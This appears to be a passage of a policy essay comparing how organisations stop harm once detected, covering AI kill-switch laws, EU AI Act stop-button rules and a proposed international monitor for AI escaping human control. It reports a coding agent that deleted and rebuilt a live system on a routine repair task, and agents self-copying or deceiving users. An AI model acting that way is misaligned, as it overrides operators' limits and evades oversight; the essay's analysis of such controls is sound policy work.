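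The bill would handle evidence better than the government did in June. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes the government for publishing neither a threshold that the models had passed nor a technical finding, and for providing no way to contest the scope of the order. The bill would at least define the grounds for an order, allow appeals and require a report to Congress. But it sets no standard of proof, and DHS would not have to publish its findings.

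Another objection is that a mandatory switch would itself be dangerous. An opinion article in CyberScoop calls it a backdoor that attackers will find, and compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. This would be a serious problem if the government held the controls or if every agent carried a hidden off switch. The bill requires neither, and a company that hosts a model already needs ways to cut off customers who break its rules. Still, an attacker who took over those systems could cut off all the model's customers at once, so developers would have to secure the systems well.

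### Businesses that depend on a halted model

Customers would suffer much of the harm from a shutdown. According to CEPA, a think tank, those who lost access in June had no warning or transition period, and they included security staff using the models to defend computer systems. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* describes how the order also cut off users in Britain, who had no say in the decision.

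The bill would require developers to notify customers of an order, but it sets no notice period and offers no compensation. A model that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day. Its customers could lose far more, because a company might pay only a few hundred dollars a day for a model that handles all its customer service. Because a false stop would cause these losses, DHS should have stronger evidence before shutting down a whole model than before suspending one account. The bill takes a similar approach by directing DHS to consider graduated measures and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

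Companies can prepare by keeping a second model ready and checking that their agents work with it. TechTarget reports that companies also want to be able to intervene when a supplier's AI misbehaves, since they can't simply shut off software that runs on someone else's premises. A contract could give this right to a company of any size, including the many the bill doesn't cover.

### California's veto and Europe's Article 14

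California came close to requiring a kill switch in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to have a way to shut them down fully in place before training began, so it would have covered unreleased models like the one in OpenAI's test. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, and companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed to be able to cut off customers' models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, a decision that Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost and ignored how risky their uses were. Lieu's bill uses the same $100 million figure and is open to the same criticism.

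The European Union's AI Act instead bases its requirement on how a system is used. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar and bring it to a "safe state", as quoted in RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026). High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and AI used in areas such as hiring, education and essential services. The EU had planned to apply most of these duties from August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that it has delayed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

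The AI Act places more duties on companies that deploy agents than Lieu's bill does. A company that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must suspend it if the company has reason to believe that using it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents are not high-risk under the Act. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, while one that removes duplicate customer records generally would not.

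They also doubt that stop buttons and rollbacks will work well for agents. An automatic kill switch works only if someone has foreseen the events that should trigger it, which is hard when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and there may not be one. If a recruitment agent has wrongly rejected 200 applicants, for example, the employer can stop it immediately, but some of those people may already have taken other jobs.

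| Measure | Requires the ability to stop? | Requires a test of it? | Requires its use? | Reaches companies that deploy agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Yes | No, only a check after an order | Yes, if DHS orders it | Only large ones that sell access |
| June 2026 export order | No | No | Yes | Not directly, but they lost the models |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yearly audit of compliance | Left mainly to the developer's own plan | Generally no |
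| EU AI Act (delayed) | Yes, for high-risk systems | Testing before sale, but no regular drills | Yes, if a deployer finds a serious risk | Yes, for high-risk uses |

### An international monitor

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international body that would look for AI systems operating outside human control and warn policymakers, researchers and the public. It would be independent of AI developers and of any single government, and philanthropists could pay for it at first. It would not require companies to have, test or use a kill switch.

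The proposal draws on interviews with 14 specialists in AI safety, computer security and investigations using public information. The monitor would collect conversations in which users noticed an AI system deceiving or disobeying them. It would also search public internet records for signs that a system was copying itself or making unexpected connections, and compare agents' actions with their reports to operators. These methods could reveal problems at both developers and companies that deploy agents, without their cooperation. But Bollinger and colleagues concede that monitoring public information alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. When they published in June, they had no confirmed case to test their methods on.

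Such a monitor would be too slow to stop many of the failures it is meant to find. Bollinger and colleagues cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that received a routine repair task in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An outside analyst could have learned from that incident but not prevented it. The monitor would be more useful against an agent that had escaped and spent weeks renting computers.

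The specialists were most confident in watching network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. Much of that data is private, so the monitor would need laws or agreements to get it. The cloud companies are also well placed to stop an escaped agent, because they can refuse to run the model it depends on. The monitor would have to persuade them to refuse, or find a government willing to order it, much as UNEP has to persuade governments and operators to repair methane leaks.

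## Which costs and incentives explain the differences

Meta, PG&E and Knight Capital each controlled the system that was doing the harm, yet each stopped it late or only in part, so lack of authority does not explain their failures. An international monitor for AI systems would lack that control and could not stop anything itself. The table compares the cases. Its last column is a judgement, and "mostly" covers a lot of variation.

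| Case | Cost of a false stop, and who bears it | Who bears the harm | Must the control sit inline? | Can a stop be undone? | Who can order a stop | What the rules require | Did stopping keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions | Interrupted service: the company and its customers | The company and people whose data it holds | Yes, to block traffic | Usually | The company | No general duty to block | Partly |
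| Forged email, US federal domains | Lost mail: agencies and the public | People the forgery deceives | Yes, at the receiving server | The policy can, a lost message often can't | Domain owner, then receiver | Rejection within a year | Mostly |
| Forged email, bulk senders | Lost mail: the sender and its customers | People the forgery deceives | Yes, at the receiving server | The policy can, a lost message often can't | Domain owner, then receiver | Mail providers require only a published policy | About half |
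| Scam ads on Meta | Lost sales: Meta and honest advertisers | Scam victims | Yes, to keep an ad from running | Yes, but not the lost sales | Meta | Varies by country | No |
| Copyrighted video on YouTube | Withheld revenue or a blocked video: the uploader | Rights holders | Yes, to act at upload | Yes | YouTube, as rights holders choose | Removal after a complaint | Yes |
| Known child-abuse images | A missing image or closed account: the user | Abused children | Yes, to act at upload | Usually | The platform | Reporting of images found | Yes for removal, no for arrests |
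| Process plants | Lost production: the owner | The owner, staff and neighbours | Yes | Yes, but restarting is risky | An automatic system | Enough protection to make the risk tolerable | Mostly |
| Older gas pipelines | Homes without gas: customers and the company | Neighbours | Yes | Yes, slowly | The operator | No general duty to refit valves | Often not |
| Methane leaks | A wasted inspection or lost output: the operator | Everyone, through warming | No | Yes | The operator or its government | Usually nothing | No |
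| Automated trading | Missed trades: the firm and its clients | The firm and other investors | Yes, for order limits | Orders can be resent at a new price | The firm or the exchange | Order limits, plus a kill switch in the EU | Mostly, with gaps |
| AI agents | An interrupted task: the company using the agent | The company, its customers and outsiders | Yes, to refuse an action | Often | The company, tool provider or model developer | Little so far | Unclear |

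### Engineering cost

If engineering cost explained the gap, stopping harm would lag behind detecting it only where controls are expensive to build. Older pipelines fit this explanation well, since a new valve site can cost more than $10 million. Network blocking also fits, because an inline device can slow or cut off everyone behind it. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security Forecast* gives the same explanation for companies' preference for monitoring AI agents.

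Several cheap ways to stop harm went unused, however. A domain owner can turn on rejection by changing one word. Citigroup's London desk added its missing limit 11 days after the 2022 error, although New York had had one for nine years. Meta's staff thought they could verify advertisers in any country within six weeks. Process plants, by contrast, pay for three sensors where one would detect the danger, and YouTube built an elaborate matching system that the law didn't require.

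Email's hidden cost, the work of finding every legitimate sender, delayed federal agencies but did not keep most of their domains from rejecting forgeries.

### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

When a security team blocks the payroll by mistake, everyone soon knows who did it. Leaving a suspicious program alone usually does no harm, and if it does, the attacker takes much of the blame.

Psychologists have studied a similar asymmetry called omission bias, in which people judge harm more leniently when someone allowed it than when someone caused it. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a preregistered meta-analysis, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples. The average difference was 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen rating of a harmful act would be harsher than a randomly chosen rating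 of a harmful omission about 62% of the time (54% to 71% across the confidence interval), compared with 50% if there were no bias.

That is a moderate effect, with some sign of publication bias, and it was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame. People may condemn a false stop more harshly than a missed one but still order the stop when they have to decide.

Fear of blame can distort decisions at work. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 315 managers in a large organisation responded to scenarios. The managers made more defensive decisions, which protect the decision-maker at the organisation's expense, when people did not feel safe speaking up about problems and the leader also did not seem authentic. Either a safe team or an authentic leader was enough to prevent the increase. The choices were hypothetical,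 and the experiment did not test whether the managers would rather stop something or let it run.

Fear of blame can lead people to act. In a 2005 survey, 93% of 824 US physicians said they practised defensive medicine, which includes unnecessary tests, antibiotics and even surgery. A doctor who misses a disease can be sued, so doctors have a reason to intervene. Whether people act or hold back to avoid blame depends on which mistake others can trace to them.

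The best field evidence comes from China. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2023), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned firms to receive either public or private appeals from citizens whenever they violated pollution standards. Public appeals to the regulator on social media substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private appeals had a smaller effect. A 2022 draft by Buntaine and colleagues put the fall in violations from public appeals at more than 60%. *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that extra "likes" and "shares" made regulators 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to investigate on site.

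Regulators had the same powers whether the appeal was public or private, so publicity made the difference. This supports half of the blame explanation, that overseers do more when others can see them doing nothing. It doesn't show that fear of a false stop had been holding them back, and some firms may have cleaned up to protect their own reputations.

Fear of blame for intervening fits the FireEye customers who turned off automatic deletion and the PG&E operator who wanted to cut off as few customers as possible. It doesn't explain why most methane alerts go unanswered, since an official who investigates a planned release has wasted a trip but risks little blame. Process plants don't fit easily either, because they stop when a limit is reached even though everyone on site notices a false shutdown. This may be because engineers set the limit long beforehand, so no operator has to take personal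 responsibility for the stop.

### Revenue lost by stopping

Meta fits this explanation best because it limited how much revenue vetting could cost and closed its China team.

In other fields, lost revenue alone explains little. Domain owners earn nothing from forged email, and a company that repairs a methane leak can sometimes sell the gas. Plant owners install automatic shutdown systems even though they lose production every time one is triggered.

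Plant owners differ from Meta in how much of the harm they would suffer themselves. Suppose shutting down a plant costs the owner $1 million and would avert a $500 million explosion. The owner should shut down if the probability of an explosion is above 0.2%, according to the threshold formula *C* / (*C* + *L*). With the same plant, sensors and danger, if neighbours bore 99% of the loss and could not recover it, the owner would have only $5 million at stake and would wait until the probability reached about 17%.

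Who bears the harm therefore explains more of the differences in the table than revenue does. It fits Meta and process plants, and much of what happens with methane, older pipelines and forged email. It also helps explain YouTube, where the threat of lawsuits turned rights holders' losses into a risk for the company.

Knight Capital is the clearest exception. It lost its own money, so incentives can't explain why it had no automatic stop. A company with a strong incentive to build a stop can still fail to realise that it needs one.

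### Audits that accept evidence of monitoring

Auditors need something to inspect, and logs are easy to show them. Kiteworks argues that companies favoured monitoring partly because it was easier to explain to auditors, but gives no data on what auditors accepted.

In its survey, organisations without audit trails good enough to serve as evidence were 20 points behind the others on purpose binding, so the companies best prepared for an audit were also more likely to put technical limits on their agents. This offers little support for the idea that good records take the place of controls.

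Kiteworks also compared organisations that the EU AI Act affects with those it doesn't. Among affected organisations, 54% had purpose binding and 74% had approval checkpoints, compared with 28% and 52% of the rest. The gap between the two controls was similar in each group (20 and 24 points). Affected organisations had more of both controls, but they may be larger or more cautious companies that would have had more even without the law.

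A field experiment in India gives better evidence that an overseer can improve its paperwork without stopping more harm. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a state environmental regulator to raise inspections to the prescribed minimum at a random set of industrial plants. An earlier version of the paper reports that these plants were more than twice as likely as the control group to be inspected and cited for violations. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, with emissions at least five times the standard, or to impose costly penalties.

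Requiring a minimum number of inspections per plant meant that inspectors visited many plants where they had less to find, although the counts of inspections and citations would have looked like a great success. The regulator had already concentrated its own inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, some of which could receive ten a year. Inspections that it chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

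Better audits can reduce pollution even without any new power to stop a polluter. Plants cut their emissions in another arm of the experiment, which reformed the audits, and the quality of the evidence mattered more than the number of visits.

The audit explanation fits Knight, which certified its compliance with only a monitor in place. It also fits the bulk-email rules, because a policy that blocks nothing can satisfy them. It partly fits pipelines, because inspectors could fault missing paperwork but not a slow shutdown. Citigroup is a counterexample, because years of criticism from its regulator and its own auditors did not lead it to add the missing limit.

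### Detectors without authority

This explanation fits UNEP's methane alerts almost by definition. The quick repair in Neuquén, where companies need a permit to release gas, suggests that authority matters, though an energetic provincial government may also have helped.

A lack of authority does not explain the cases of Meta, Knight and OpenAI, which could all have stopped their own systems at any time. PG&E also had authority as a company, but a legal power is of little use unless a particular person expects to use it, and on the night of the San Bruno explosion nobody had clearly taken charge.

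Clear authority to act may not be enough. The Chinese regulators could have investigated the firms that citizens reported privately, but they did more when the reports were public.

### When detection is the weaker part

All five explanations start from the often mistaken idea that organisations notice harm well enough and then fail to stop it. On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Thirty-eight cars left the track, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, and about 2,100 residents had to leave their homes.

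Trackside detectors on US railways measure the temperature of each passing bearing. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024), Norfolk Southern's system radioed a train's crew only when a bearing was more than 200°F hotter than the surrounding air. It sent lesser warnings, including those for a sudden rise in temperature, to an analyst.

| Place | Reading above air temperature | What the system did |
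|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 38°F | Nothing |
| Salem, about 8:13 p.m. | 103°F | Sent the analyst a non-critical alert |
| East Palestine, about 8:52 p.m. | 253°F | Told the crew to stop |

The crew heard the alarm about a minute before the derailment. The engineer was already slowing down for a red signal.

At Salem, a security camera not owned by the railway filmed the bearing on fire. The detector read only 103°F because it measures the outside of the bearing, where heat from inside can take 30 to 60 minutes to show, according to NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release*. A bearing can also go from below the alarm temperature to seizing in less than a minute.

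The only analyst on duty for the whole railway missed the Salem alert while dealing with three more-urgent alarms on other trains. But the NTSB found that noticing it would not have prevented the derailment, because under company rules he would have watched the readings from later detectors, and the next one was in East Palestine. The Federal Railroad Administration put more weight on the organisation, finding that the detectors had worked as designed and that the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed to the accident. The procedures set no deadline for following up an alert.

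The two accounts are compatible. The reading at Salem badly understated the danger, but the system did detect an abnormal jump, and the company's rules did not require anyone to stop the train in response. Whether the rules should have required a stop depends on how many such jumps turn out to be harmless.

Lower thresholds cause false stops of their own. The rail industry's trade body, AAR, says that since July 2025 railways have had to take a car out of service when a bearing reaches 170°F, down from 200°F, if they confirm that it is hotter than other bearings. AAR added this condition because healthy bearings can get very hot in the sun. A 170°F threshold would not have stopped the train at Salem. Fortune (2024) points out that the railways' other promise, to space detectors an average of 15 miles apart, would not have helped either. The last two gaps before the derailment were 10 and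 20 miles, which already average 15. Investigators wanted more research before anyone settled on a detector spacing or temperature threshold.

A maximum distance between detectors might do more than an average. If the reading rose evenly after Salem, a detector halfway to East Palestine would have measured about 178°F some 20 minutes before the derailment. With a stopping threshold of 170°F, that could have been enough to stop the train in time. Bearings don't heat so evenly, but this rough estimate suggests that the railway needed another detector as well as a stricter rule. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that federal rules require neither the detectors nor any temperature at which a train must stop. The U.S. Senate bill *Railway Safety Act of 2026* includes a section on defect detection systems.

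Network intruders also go unnoticed for a long time. In the intrusions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025, the median time to detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers. Only 52% of victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves. Outsiders told 34%, and the attackers announced themselves to the remaining 14%, usually to demand a ransom.

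Judging by the SANS survey, security teams often respond within hours of confirming a threat, so in many intrusions the longer delay probably comes before detection. However, the SANS survey and Mandiant's data cover different companies. Mandiant mostly sees attacks serious enough to require outside investigators, which leaves out those that a company caught within minutes and those that nobody has found. During some of the time counted as undetected, staff may also have received alerts and dismissed them, as happened at Target.

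Faster detection alone won't be enough for some of these attacks, because an analyst can't read an alert and respond in time. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, and Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

In the Indian inspection study, Duflo and colleagues also found weak detection, concluding that the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The objection therefore defeats any general claim that organisations are good at noticing harm. It applies much less to Meta, whose software had already assigned a high probability of fraud to many of the advertisers the company left in place. Detecting harm and stopping it are also hard to separate, because an organisation with a weak detector has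 a good reason not to let it trigger a stop.

### Cases that became known because they failed

Target, San Bruno and Knight Capital are famous because the harm was stopped too late. A valve that closes on time leaves little more than a maintenance record. A collection of well-documented cases therefore exaggerates how common the gap is, possibly by a lot.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies can stop harm promptly and have a 1% chance of a disaster each year, while the other 100 can't and have a 20% chance. In an average year, the first group will have nine disasters and the second will have 20. Someone who studies only disasters will find the gap in 69% of them, although only 10% of companies have it.

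Complete counts avoid part of this problem. Berezin scanned a million domains whether or not forgers had used them, and UNEP publishes a response rate for all its alerts. But people count email policies and methane alerts partly because they already suspect something is wrong there, so these fields can't represent technology oversight in general.

Comparisons within a field are more reliable. Federal agencies and bulk senders used the same email standard under different rules, and Meta's scam ads fell where a government required the company to verify advertisers. The selection of dramatic cases doesn't explain those differences, though other differences between the groups might. The record is therefore better evidence of what makes stopping harm more likely than of how often efforts to stop it fail.

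### When leaving things running is right

Some of what looks like neglect is good judgement. Many intrusion systems are rightly left in monitor-only mode because their alerts are mostly false. The DMARC email policy "p=none", which requests no action against messages that fail authentication, is also sensible for domains whose staff post to mailing lists, since lists can cause legitimate messages to fail. The National Academies' majority made a similar argument against refitting every old pipeline valve.

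The defence is much weaker for methane, since satellites rarely detect a leak that isn't there and replying to an email takes little effort. It also doesn't excuse Meta's leniency towards advertisers it thought were probably frauds, once the victims' losses are taken into account.

Poor alerts justify monitor-only mode only if someone studies the results, as Trend Micro does before it allows a rule to start blocking. Domain owners who publish "p=none" without an address for reports receive no DMARC reports, so they can't be waiting for better evidence from DMARC.
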